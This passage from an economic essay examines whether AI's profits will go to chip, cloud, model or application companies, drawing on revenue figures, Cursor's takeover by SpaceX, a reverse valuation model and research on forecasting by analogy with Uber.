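Only the web could satisfy all three claims. It does if we count Google, leave out Amazon, and call search advertising unforeseen because the portals had seen so little value in search.

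## Where the money from AI is going

Premise 4 of the analogy is that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies in the respects that matter. By late 2026, chip companies were making the clearest profits from AI. The model companies had very large sales but unsteady results, and the best-known new application company had sold itself to a firm that trains its own models.

These facts aren't enough to refute the analogy, because Uber had been carrying passengers for only a year at the same point after the iPhone's launch. But Apple went on to make the largest profits from smartphones, so the makers' early lead may last.

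### Sales figures that don't match

AI companies describe their sales in several ways, and mixing them up can make one company look much larger than another.

- **Recognised revenue** is what a company has earned in a past period under accounting rules. Anthropic's was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025.
- **A run rate**, or annualised revenue, is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's passed $47 billion in May 2026, ten times its revenue for the whole of 2025.
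- **Gross sales** include everything the customer pays, even the part that a partner such as a cloud company keeps.
- **Net sales** leave that part out.

In September 2026, news reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. Sources later told Axios that this figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does (*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, October 2026). By OpenAI's own accounting method, annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, December 2026).

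Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $68 billion. On the fuller count, Anthropic and OpenAI were about level in the autumn, although comparing the $68 billion with OpenAI's $50 billion makes Anthropic look a third larger. The difference between gross and net matters less for Anthropic. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, cites Reuters reports that 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through cloud marketplaces, which took about 16 percent of those sales in fees, or less than 8 percent of its total revenue.

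### Profit by layer

| Layer | Company | Sales | Profit or loss | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | $115.8 billion (latest quarter) | $77.5 billion operating profit | Over $5 trillion (October 2025) |
| Cloud | Amazon's cloud business | $129 billion (2025) | $46 billion operating profit | Part of Amazon |
| Models | Anthropic | $17 billion (third quarter of 2026) | Operating loss | About $2.2 trillion (December 2026) |
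| Models | OpenAI | $10 billion (third quarter of 2026) | $10.9 billion adjusted operating loss | $852 billion (March 2026) |
| Applications | Cursor | $2.7 billion (run rate, mid-2026) | Not public | $60 billion (2026 takeover) |
| Applications | Harvey | Over $100 million (run rate, August 2025) | Not public | $8 billion (December 2025) |

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, doubled its sales in a year and kept 67% of them as operating profit. In three months it made about 55 times as much operating profit as Uber, and 1.5 times OpenAI's annual revenue. More than half of its sales went to the largest cloud companies, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, so it would be badly hurt if those customers stopped buying, as happened to Cisco after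 2000.

Profit from AI in the cloud is harder to measure because Amazon's accounts don't separate AI from ordinary computing. The costs are clearer, and Evans puts the four biggest cloud companies' infrastructure spending at about $400 billion in 2025, with at least $650 billion planned for 2026. SpaceX, which trains the Grok models, has also become a cloud supplier, and its AI division leases computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that the division's sales nearly tripled in one quarter to $7.6 billion, partly because SpaceX bought Cursor. SpaceX as a whole made an operating profit of $2.8 billion that quarter and invested $19.6 billion.

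Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, but reported a net loss of $80.7 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, attributes $72.4 billion of the loss to non-cash charges. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the company's rising value forced it to revalue notes that investors could exchange for shares. By his reading, it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent over those six months. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company then grew more slowly and returned to an operating loss in the third quarter.

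On 19 November Anthropic sold shares worth about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever, and first-day trading put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion. By 4 December the shares were 45 percent above the offer price, making the company worth about $2.2 trillion. OpenAI lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, according to figures The Next Web published in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026).

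### How Cursor's supplier became its rival

Cursor, a program for writing software with AI, is the closest the AI boom has come to producing a new application giant. Four MIT students founded the company behind it, Anysphere, in 2022. Early versions of Cursor depended on other companies' models, especially Anthropic's. 鲍's *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a Chinese article that draws on other reporters' interviews with employees, gives the fullest account of what happened next.

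Cursor's annualised revenue passed $1 billion in late 2025 and reached about $2.7 billion by mid-2026. Its gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct cost of serving customers, was persistently negative. One employee said Cursor's payments at first made up 40 to 50 percent of Anthropic's revenue.

Anthropic then launched Claude Code, a *coding agent*, or program that uses an AI model to plan, write and test software with little supervision. Its executives had privately assured Cursor's managers that Claude Code was more a research project than a major commercial effort. By February 2026, Claude Code's annualised revenue was $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's. Anthropic had also cut off another coding company, Windsurf, from its models while Windsurf was in takeover talks. Google later hired Windsurf's leaders and licensed its technology for about $2.4 billion,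 and the coding company Cognition bought the rest of Windsurf.

In January 2026 Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, called an urgent staff meeting and announced that Cursor needed its own models. Its engineers built one, Composer, on top of Kimi, a Chinese model that its developer, Moonshot, lets anyone download. This reduced Cursor's costs, and 钛媒体's column *Cursor做到600亿美元，还是没逃出模型厂的手掌心* ("Cursor reached $60 billion but still didn't escape the model makers' grip") reports that its margins improved.

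But training models takes a great deal of computing power. In April SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion or, if it chose not to, pay Cursor $10 billion. In June it signed a binding deal to buy the company entirely with shares (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). When the takeover closed in August, Cursor (2026) told customers that SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models that were cheaper to run.

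Competition had not eased. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond*, reports that some companies were leaving both products for free software that connects a model of their choice to their code, and that this could cut their bills by up to 97 percent.

Cursor's early investors did extremely well when SpaceX bought its four-year-old maker, Anysphere, for more than three times what Facebook had paid for WhatsApp. So an application company can still make its backers rich even when its supplier competes with it. But Cursor didn't find an unforeseen use for AI. Microsoft's GitHub and OpenAI had introduced a coding assistant, Copilot, in 2021, before Anysphere existed.

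### Are the models interchangeable?

In February 2026 Evans argued that companies like OpenAI will struggle to keep the value they create. About half a dozen organisations were releasing models of nearly equal ability and overtaking one another every few weeks. He knew of no mechanism that would let one of them build a lead the others couldn't match, as Microsoft did with the network effect that protected Windows. People who use a product built on an AI model usually don't know or care which model it is.

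ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users at the time, but only 5 percent of them paid. Eighty percent had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, which is under three a day. Evans compares chatbots to web browsers because both are little more than a box for input and a box for output. Makers soon run out of ways to make theirs different, so firms with strong brands and distribution, such as Google and Meta, gain the advantage. He thinks models may end up as infrastructure that sells for little more than it costs to run, but that this could change if models learn continuously from their users or if firms have data that rivals can't get.

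Evans's argument combines two predictions, and events in the ten months since then have supported the first, that customers can easily leave, more than the second. OpenAI's revenue stalled in the autumn even though it reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September. Anthropic, which Evans had described as almost unknown to consumers, grew from an annualised $14 billion in revenue in February to $17 billion in a single quarter. A newcomer could hardly have caught up so fast if OpenAI had held its customers the way Microsoft held Windows users.

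Data on prices support a similar conclusion. AI companies charge developers by the *token*, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Peterson uses data from Vercel, a cloud company that passes developers' requests on to many models. The number of OpenAI tokens used through Vercel nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but their total value at list prices rose only about 15 percent. Vercel's customers may not be typical.

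Evans's second prediction, that the value will move to other companies' products, has done worse so far. Anthropic reportedly kept more than 80 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of running its models, before paying distributors or training new models. Sellers of a commodity don't earn margins like that. Model companies have also made a lot of money from coding agents, the most successful new kind of AI product since ChatGPT. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and OpenAI sells Codex. But Claude Code's $2.5 billion was only about 18 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in February, and most of the rest came from its other products and its sales to developers.

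Customers can therefore switch models easily while most of the money still goes to the model companies, at least as long as only a few companies can build the best models.

### What the valuations require

Investors who pay $2.2 trillion for Anthropic must expect it to keep a great deal of the value. Peterson works out how much by running an ordinary valuation backwards. An analyst normally forecasts a company's sales and calculates what it is worth. Peterson starts with the price investors paid and calculates the sales that would justify it. Leaving out two adjustment factors, his equation is

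P = Σ R<sub>t</sub>m<sub>t</sub>/(1 + r)<sup>t</sup> + R<sub>10</sub>m<sub>10</sub>(1 + g)/[(r − g)(1 + r)<sup>10</sup>],

where the sum runs over the next ten years. P is the price, R<sub>t</sub> is revenue in year t, and m<sub>t</sub> is the share of revenue left as cash after all costs, taxes and investment. Investors require a yearly return of r, and cash grows at a rate of g after year ten. The first part is the value of ten years of cash, and the second is the value of everything after that.

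He uses OpenAI's $852 billion price from March 2026 and Anthropic's $965 billion price from May. Revenue starts at each company's run rate at the time, $24 billion for OpenAI and $47 billion for Anthropic, and grows by the same percentage each year. The cash margin begins at minus 10 percent and rises steadily for ten years, and g is 2 percent. The answer depends heavily on the return and the final margin.

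| Return investors require | Final cash margin | OpenAI's revenue in year ten | Anthropic's revenue in year ten | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 25 percent | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion | $2.79 trillion |
| 15 percent | 40 percent | $797 billion | $879 billion | $1.68 trillion |
| 10 percent | 25 percent | $571 billion | $638 billion | $1.21 trillion |
| 10 percent | 40 percent | $347 billion | $386 billion | $733 billion |

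In the most demanding case, OpenAI would produce about $330 billion of cash in year ten, more than two and a half times Apple's operating profit in 2024. If that cash then grew 2 percent a year forever, the cash from later years would be worth about $2.6 trillion in year ten. Discounted at 15 percent a year for ten years, that is about $640 billion today, or three quarters of the price investors paid. So most of the price depends on the cash OpenAI produces after 2036.

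The research firm Gartner forecast that the world would spend about $1.04 trillion on AI software and services in 2026. If spending reached $5 trillion by 2036, a number Peterson chose for illustration, the two companies would need 56 percent of it in the most demanding case and 15 percent in the easiest. Even the easiest case assumes a higher margin than that of ServiceNow, a very profitable software company, and requires OpenAI to grow by 31 percent a year for a decade.

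Peterson's starting prices already look low. He also tried a price of $2 trillion for Anthropic, and the stock market has since valued the company above that. At $2 trillion, Anthropic alone would need between $820 billion and $3.1 trillion of revenue in year ten. Its sales have grown since May, but even doubling the starting sales figures lowers the requirement by only 2 or 3 percent. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in between 2026 and 2030. Adding this shortfall to the most demanding case raises OpenAI's revenue requirement to $1.63 trillion.

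The calculation shows that today's prices are probably much too high if the Uber analogy holds and independent application companies take most of the value. It can't show whether investors are right. They may be too optimistic, or they may expect AI to start improving itself and open markets that nobody can yet size, which Mowshowitz sees as Anthropic's core business plan.

### Royalties and ownership stakes

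The model companies can also justify their prices by taking a share of what other companies earn with AI. In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, proposed licensing deals and payments tied to results in fields such as drug discovery. If a model helped find a drug, the model's developer could collect a royalty on the drug's sales as well as a fee for tokens. OpenAI also owns part of Thrive Holdings, which buys accounting and IT-services firms, and controls a separate company that installs AI for businesses. Anthropic bought a biotechnology startup, Coefficient Bio, and reportedly took a minority stake in a new AI services company.

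Deals like these would let a model company profit from uses it had not thought of. Apple's commission covered only digital products, but a royalty could also cover physical goods and services.

There isn't much money in it yet. Peterson describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments and the biotechnology company Ginkgo ran them in an automated laboratory. The project cut the cost of making one protein by 40 percent. Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work, and neither company has disclosed whether OpenAI gets a share. A services business as large as the consulting firm Accenture would supply only about 3 percent of the cash needed to justify either valuation in the demanding case.

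Partners can also leave. The robot maker Figure dropped OpenAI's models in 2025 and built its own because it needed AI designed specifically for its robots. The firms with the most to share may be those that least need a partner.

### Who owns what AI needs

Before most of this happened, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj (2024) argued in *Old Moats for New Models*, using theories like Teece's, that established technology companies would dominate instead. They reasoned that knowledge of how to build models spreads quickly but computing power, data and distribution don't, so the companies that own them could confine newcomers to minor roles. They thought the best hope for open models might be a large company that gave its models away to hurt its rivals, as Meta was doing at the time.

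They were right that newcomers would depend on established firms. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, by Mowshowitz's count, and its suppliers Amazon and Google are also shareholders. In 2025 it spent $1.59 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue. But Anthropic is worth more than $2 trillion, so its role isn't minor, and the best open models now come from China.

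Startups that serve a single profession, such as Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, face a different threat. Hydari and Muzaffar argue that customers used to buy such products whole because connecting the parts cost them too much, and that general agents such as ChatGPT and Claude can now connect the parts cheaply. A startup can respond by letting those agents use its software, but its customers' attention may then shift to the agents.

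They think it should keep whatever makes someone answerable for the result. An agent can draft a company's accounts, but an audit also needs evidence, review and a qualified person's signature. Citation checking can become a cheap service inside someone else's agent, but a lawyer is still responsible for a brief filed in court. Even this protection can fade, as it did when courts came to accept software for much of the document review that lawyers once did by hand.

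Hydari and Muzaffar offer no sales figures, but their theory fits Cursor quite well. Programmers can test code by running it, so switching tools carries little risk. The theory is less reassuring for Harvey than it seems, because the established law firm signs the legal work and may therefore keep the profit.

Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, treats the whole question as open. He combines two uncertainties, how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build one, into four scenarios:

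- **Generic AI:** models are interchangeable and cheap to build. Value moves to applications and to firms with good distribution.
- **Brent Crude AI:** models are interchangeable but expensive to build, like oil from a costly well. Value collects in infrastructure, with some room for applications.
- **Specialized Frontiers:** general models are interchangeable, but firms with private data build better ones for particular industries.
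- **Big AI:** the best models stay ahead and cost more with each generation. The largest companies take most of the value.

Suppliers of chips and computing power win in all four scenarios. Only Big AI would justify the model companies' valuations. The Uber analogy fits Generic AI best, but building a leading model in late 2026 is expensive. The present seems to fall between Brent Crude AI and Big AI, with customers switching easily among a few expensive suppliers. Gahntz is trying to persuade European governments to keep the market open, so he has reason to stress that it could still change.

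### How AI differs from the smartphone

A model company can enter a new market where the work is text, numbers or code far more easily than Apple could have entered the taxi business, because the model that writes software can also draft contracts and check accounts. Hydari and Muzaffar point out that the company can spread the cost of improving its model over every industry that uses it, while only lawyers pay for a legal startup's work. This advantage is smaller where the work is physical or requires a licence. Even in ordinary offices, customers evidently need more than a good model, since Anthropic is spending $100 million to train 10,000 engineers who will help them put AI to use.

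A model company also gets paid each time someone uses a product built on its model, whereas Apple was never paid for Uber rides. Suppose an application company charges $20 a month and a typical customer uses $8 worth of tokens, leaving $12 for everything else. A customer who comes to rely on the product as it improves may use $25 worth, so the company loses money on its most enthusiastic users. Cursor's negative margins suggest that this can happen on a large scale. But the model company can't charge too much, because high fees can make new applications unprofitable and leave it with fewer customers.

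A model company can also withhold its strongest model altogether and compete with firms that are using a weaker one. Apple reserved some of the iPhone's features for itself, such as the chip for contactless payments, which outside developers could not fully use for years, but it sold everyone the same phone. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He cited safety, but a pause like this leaves outside developers with older models than Anthropic's own staff have.

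The most unusual difference is that AI can help look for its own uses. This could let the company that owns a model make as many attempts as a thousand outsiders. But one model may keep proposing similar ideas, which would make many of those attempts redundant. Someone also has to test each idea on real customers or in a laboratory. Outsiders can use AI to search too, and they know things about their own industries that the model company doesn't.

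### Open models and private data

Open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained model so that anyone can run or adapt it, help the application companies. Cursor used one to reduce its dependence on Anthropic. In December 2026 the researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed models on sale. In February, Evans had estimated that China's models were six months behind. Open-weight models accounted for 29 percent of the token volume on Vercel's service in the summer of 2026.

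Smartphone app makers had no equivalent of open AI models, since nobody gave away a phone almost as good as Apple's. An application company whose supplier raises prices can now threaten to switch to an open model, provided its customers will accept a slightly weaker one. It would still have to pay for computing. This may be one reason Nvidia, which profits whichever model people run, has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Moonshot and other makers of open models may also stop publishing their best ones if they catch up with the leaders.

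The second is data that customers keep private. Evans notes that general models have not been trained on what happens inside companies' business software or on the millions of spreadsheets at investment banks. Large customers' contracts increasingly forbid AI companies to train on their data. An application company that works inside a bank for years may learn things that no model company can find out, which is an example of von Hippel's sticky information. But the bank usually owns the data and can take it to another supplier, so private data is a better reason to expect gains from AI for banks than for startups.

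### ChatGPT as a surprise to its maker

ChatGPT is the hardest case for the view that a technology's makers lack the imagination to find new uses for it and outsiders have to supply them. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it*, in MIT Technology Review, Will Douglas Heaven (2023) interviewed four of those people, who had not expected anything like the response it got. OpenAI had already been selling access to similar models since 2020.

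Outside developers therefore had more than two years to build this product first. Some built successful businesses on OpenAI's models, most famously Jasper, which wrote marketing copy and which investors valued at $1.5 billion in October 2022. But OpenAI itself found the bigger use, by accident, with ChatGPT. It could do much of the same work as Jasper for free, and Jasper was laying off staff by the following summer.

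ChatGPT was an unforeseen use only in the sense that even the companies working on chatbots underestimated how many people would want one. Computer scientists had been building conversation programs since the 1960s. Google had demonstrated one based on a large language model in 2021 but had not released it widely, and Meta had put one online in August 2022. ChatGPT's case is close to Uber's, except that the obstacle was mostly doubt about the product, whereas Uber's was the law.

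ChatGPT supports the analogy's conclusion in one sense, since OpenAI found an unexpectedly valuable use for AI and became one of the most valuable private companies in the world. But it counts against the usual inference that the firm that finds such a use will be an outsider. It also shows that the lead from finding one can be short, since Anthropic and Google both released rival chatbots in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT came out. OpenAI still has far more users than Anthropic, but it was losing over $3 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026.

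## How well analogies forecast winners

One can cite ChatGPT for or against the Uber analogy, depending on which part of its history one picks. The same is true of many famous companies, so it matters how often people who reason from past cases predict the future correctly.

### From a past case to a forecast

Forecasting by analogy means choosing a past case, matching its parts to the present, and expecting the same outcome, and each of these steps can go wrong.

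The choice of analogy can determine the forecast. Nielsen, in *How Big Is AI?*, compares AI to the internet, the Industrial Revolution, a cleverer species and a god. He thinks that if AI stopped improving now, its effect might level off near the internet's. If AI is a successor to the Industrial Revolution, he expects it to make living standards ten times higher in about 30 years.

People also tend to stop at the first analogy that suits them. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, recall that American officials approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, because they thought it resembled the British port of Milford Haven. Milford Haven was too new to be good evidence, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground near it and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil. People who called Uber a winner in 2016, when it was losing $3 billion a year, were also relying on a case whose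 outcome wasn't yet known.

Matching the parts of the analogy is no easier, since Sam Altman and Digital Native disagree about whether AI has had its equivalent of the iPhone yet. Uber's success may also have depended on something that nobody thought to match. Uber needed regulators who didn't enforce the law and far more money than its rivals, and an AI startup can resemble it in every visible way without having either.

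Analogies may work better for running a business than for predicting who will win. McKinsey Quarterly gives the example of Charles Merrill, co-founder of the brokerage Merrill Lynch, who took ideas from the supermarket chain Safeway, which he knew at first hand. Merrill could drop any idea that didn't suit a brokerage, unlike a forecaster, who has to commit to the analogy and wait for the outcome.

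In 2005 Giovanni Gavetti, Daniel Levinthal and Jan Rivkin studied Merrill's kind of reasoning with a computer simulation. The simulated managers enter an unfamiliar industry where the value of each decision depends on the others, so improving one thing at a time often leads to a dead end. They pick a few visible features of the new industry, find a familiar industry that shares those features, and copy its broad policies before looking for improvements.

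In the model, analogies helped most when managers picked features that distinguish similar industries from different ones. Knowing more industries kept improving their results, while more experience of the same industries soon stopped helping. Neither helped managers who looked at the wrong features, and following an analogy too strictly could do harm. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they illustrate the main difficulty in drawing analogies to AI, which is that nobody yet knows which features matter.

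### One analogy or many

*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) reports the best-known experiment on forecasting by analogy. Experts received disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a sit-in by artists at a gallery. For each conflict, they chose from a list of three to six possible outcomes.

Some experts simply made a prediction. Others listed similar cases they knew, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and noted which outcome it pointed to. The researchers then used the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast.

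| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28 percent |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32 percent |
| Structured analogies, all | 46 percent |
| Structured analogies, one case recalled | 38 percent |
| Structured analogies, two or more cases recalled | 56 percent |
| Two or more cases, with direct experience of the closest | 60 percent |

An expert with a single analogy therefore did only a little better than one with no method, and most people who cite Uber have only one. Experts also made 22 predictions that contradicted the analogies they had listed, and 25 percent of those predictions were correct. If they had followed their analogies, 45 percent would have been correct.

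The 46 percent figure somewhat overstates the method's accuracy. Green and Armstrong counted 44 forecasts as unaided judgement because the experts who made them had been asked to use analogies but couldn't think of any. Including those forecasts lowers the method's accuracy to roughly 42 percent. They also did not assign experts to methods at random, and people who can recall several similar conflicts may be better forecasters anyway.

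A later test found a much smaller benefit. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (2014), Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues asked experts to predict the results of two government programmes, one of which subsidised laptops for students. Listing analogies before forecasting cut the average error by 8.4 percent, but increased it on two of the five questions. Five experts who met, compared their analogies and agreed on a forecast cut the error by 54.4 percent. But this was a single, highly expert group, and Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from collaboration.

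Another approach is to collect a large set of similar cases, called a *reference class*, before looking closely at the one in question. Psychologists call this the *outside view*. Green and Armstrong retell a story about Daniel Kahneman, whose team was designing a school course and expected to finish a proposal in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked a colleague how similar teams had done. The colleague said that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years to finish.

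*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) studied private-equity investors, who buy whole companies, and found that a reference class performed better than a few analogies the investors already knew. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes what appears to be the same experiment. A group that planned an investment step by step expected a return of about 50 percent, then saw that this was more than double the return on the most similar deals. Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns* also reports that investors were optimistic about the deals they knew best, but by less, expecting returns 50 percent higher on their own deals than on similar ones.

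Lovallo and his co-authors also forecast how much money films would make. Ordinary filmgoers rated how similar a new film sounded to earlier ones, and the forecast was an average of the earlier films' takings, weighted by those ratings. If a new film scores 8 for similarity to a film that made $100 million and 2 for similarity to one that made $20 million, the forecast is (8 × 100 + 2 × 20)/10, or $84 million.

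*Deciding How to Decide* (Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke, 2013) reports that, for 19 films, forecasts based on a comparison set of past films were on average twice as accurate as those from expert opinion and standard statistical methods. In McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*, Lovallo says that the comparison set contained 40 films. The head of a major studio told McKinsey's consultants that he normally used only one past film for a forecast.

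Adding cases doesn't always help. When Green and Armstrong pooled all their experts' analogies instead of using each expert's closest one, accuracy fell to 39 or 40 percent. This result may differ from the film study's because Green and Armstrong's experts listed whatever cases came to mind, while the film researchers used a prepared set with known results.

General technologies are much more like the conflicts than the films. There are only a handful of them, people remember the famous ones, and researchers dispute who won. Of the five earlier technologies with a clear answer, users beat makers in two. If we start by treating every rate as equally likely, those five results leave a 90 percent chance that the true rate is between 15 and 73 percent. Even this range assumes the five are a fair sample, which they aren't.

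There is little direct evidence on technology. *Forecasting the future of technology by analogy* (Schnaars, 2009) examined two of the longest-running examples from the twentieth century. It concluded that analogy misled forecasters about demand more than it helped them, but two cases are too few to show that this is usually true.

### Uber for laundry, Uber for doctors

Investors have tried picking winners by analogy with Uber. In the early 2010s, founders pitched dozens of companies as "Uber for" other services. Fortune's *uber nomics* (2014) reported that more than $2 billion had gone into on-demand mobile services in a year. It named Washio for laundry, Zeel for massages and Minibar for alcohol. Washio closed in 2016, a larger alcohol seller bought Minibar in 2021, and Zeel was still in business in 2024.

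In 2019 Alexis Madrigal of The Atlantic checked on 105 "Uber for X" companies, in an article that also appeared on Nextgov as *The Servant Economy*. According to an extract in Spotlight on Poverty's *The Servant Economy*, they included eight Ubers for doctors, six companies delivering alcohol and five doing laundry. Madrigal thought competition was fierce because the ideas were "not rocket science". When an analogy is obvious, many companies follow it into the same few markets.

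Homejoy, which sent cleaners to people's homes, shows how the comparison could fail. It raised about $40 million and closed in July 2015. Its founders blamed lawsuits over whether its cleaners were employees, which made it harder to raise more money. It also attracted customers with heavily discounted first visits, and too few came back at full price.

The cleaning service's app resembled Uber's, but its customers wanted something different. A passenger usually wants the nearest car, whoever drives it, while a household that likes its cleaner wants the same person next time and can hire that person directly. Suppose the company loses $40 on a customer's first visit and earns $10 on each later one. It needs four more visits to break even, so if most customers leave or hire the cleaner privately before then, it loses more money the faster it grows.

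Some people predicted this. In a 2016 New York Times column quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Uber-Style Servant Economy*, Farhad Manjoo argued that Uber could undercut the high cost of owning a car, and that few other markets had so much waste to remove. The investor Hunter Walk told him that services people rarely needed and that weren't worth much "were a trap". Manjoo also doubted food-related services because their margins were low, but DoorDash, which delivers restaurant meals, was worth about $60 billion after its first day of trading in 2020. Uber's own delivery business is now almost as large as its rides business.

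Many companies built on the analogy failed, but at least one, which critics had also misjudged, was a very large success. The failures don't prove that the analogy was a bad way to choose companies, since most startups fail regardless of their founders' reasoning. A fair test would compare these companies with others that raised money in the same years.

### Scoring a forecast from 2023

Most versions of the Uber analogy give no date, so nobody can check them. Digital Native's essay does give one, predicting that AI's "killer apps" would begin to emerge between about the end of March and the end of September 2024.

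The essay doesn't define a killer app, so we count a product as one if it runs on generative AI, its annualised revenue first passed $10 million between those dates, and that revenue passed $1 billion by December 2026. We chose $10 million to mark the start of rapid growth and $1 billion to exclude fads like Lensa.

Cursor almost certainly qualifies. TechCrunch reported that its annualised revenue was about $4 million in April 2024, and that by October it was making about $4 million a month. It passed $1 billion a year in late 2025. ChatGPT and GitHub's Copilot don't qualify because they had passed $10 million before the essay appeared, and Claude Code doesn't because it came out in February 2025, about five months too late.

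The forecast was for several products, and by this rule it was right about the timing of at least one. It was not a difficult forecast, since investors were putting a lot of money into AI. Someone who had never heard of Uber might also have guessed that a big product would take off within a year.

The timing also depends on which events we match. Digital Native used mobile companies' founding dates, and Uber was founded 21 months after the iPhone went on sale. But Cursor's maker was founded in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, which is too early to fit that pattern. If we instead use Uber's first paying passengers, 37 months after the iPhone's launch, the equivalent date for AI is the end of 2025, when Cursor was already earning $1 billion a year.

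Cursor's success bore out the forecast but gives less support to the rest of the Uber analogy. Its use was not unforeseen, because Copilot had already made AI-assisted coding familiar. Cursor's maker was independent during the product's rise but now belongs to SpaceX.

A forecaster can correctly predict how a technology will be used and still choose the wrong company. According to Digital Native, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz invested $500,000 in Instagram, then put $5 million into PicPlz, a rival photo app, in 2010. PicPlz closed in 2012, the year Facebook bought Instagram.

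### Uses that nobody can name

A prediction that unforeseen uses will win is hard to test. Forecasters can't name the use in advance, because it would then be foreseen, and without a named use, people can look at whatever won and decide afterwards that nobody saw it coming.

The prediction isn't contradictory. Someone can sensibly expect a stranger to win the lottery without knowing which one.

The second half of the problem is harder to solve because almost any success is unforeseen if we describe it in enough detail. Ordering a car by phone was a familiar idea in 2007, but nobody in the phone or taxi business seems to have been planning for people to pay an unlicensed driver through an app. Everyone in the field knew about chatbots before ChatGPT, but its makers didn't expect hundreds of millions of people to use it.

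To make the claim testable, people would have to fix its terms in advance:

- **A date.** For example, the list of expected uses closes on 31 December 2026, and the result is due ten years later.
- **A list of expected uses.** A panel writes it from company plans, patents and products already on sale, and describes each use closely enough to tell it apart from similar ones.
- **A measure of winning.** This could be total operating profit from AI over the ten years.
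- **A judge.** People who don't know how much each business earned decide whether its main use was on the list.

The longer the list, the fewer uses would count as unforeseen, and with a thousand entries hardly any would. One solution is to have the panel divide 100 percent of the expected profit among the listed uses and a category called "something else". Any use that the panel gave less than 1 percent would count as unforeseen, as would everything in "something else".

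Believers in the Uber analogy could also dispute the panel's forecast with one of their own. Suppose the panel expects unforeseen uses to earn 20 percent of the profit, and a believer expects more than half. The believer would be closer if the share turned out to be 70 percent, and the panel would be closer if it was 10 percent. Forecasters should answer a separate question about who will own the winning uses.

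One result in 2036 would still be weak evidence, but researchers could run the same test now on old lists. In 1878 Thomas Edison published ten possible uses for the phonograph. Recorded music, which became the main use, was on the list, although Edison put dictation first. Researchers who only checked the list would count music as foreseen, but a forecast of each use's share of profit might have shown that Edison badly underrated it.

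In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. This result measures how many expected innovations arrived. To test the Uber analogy, researchers would need to start with the most profitable uses of computers in 2000 and check how many were on the list.
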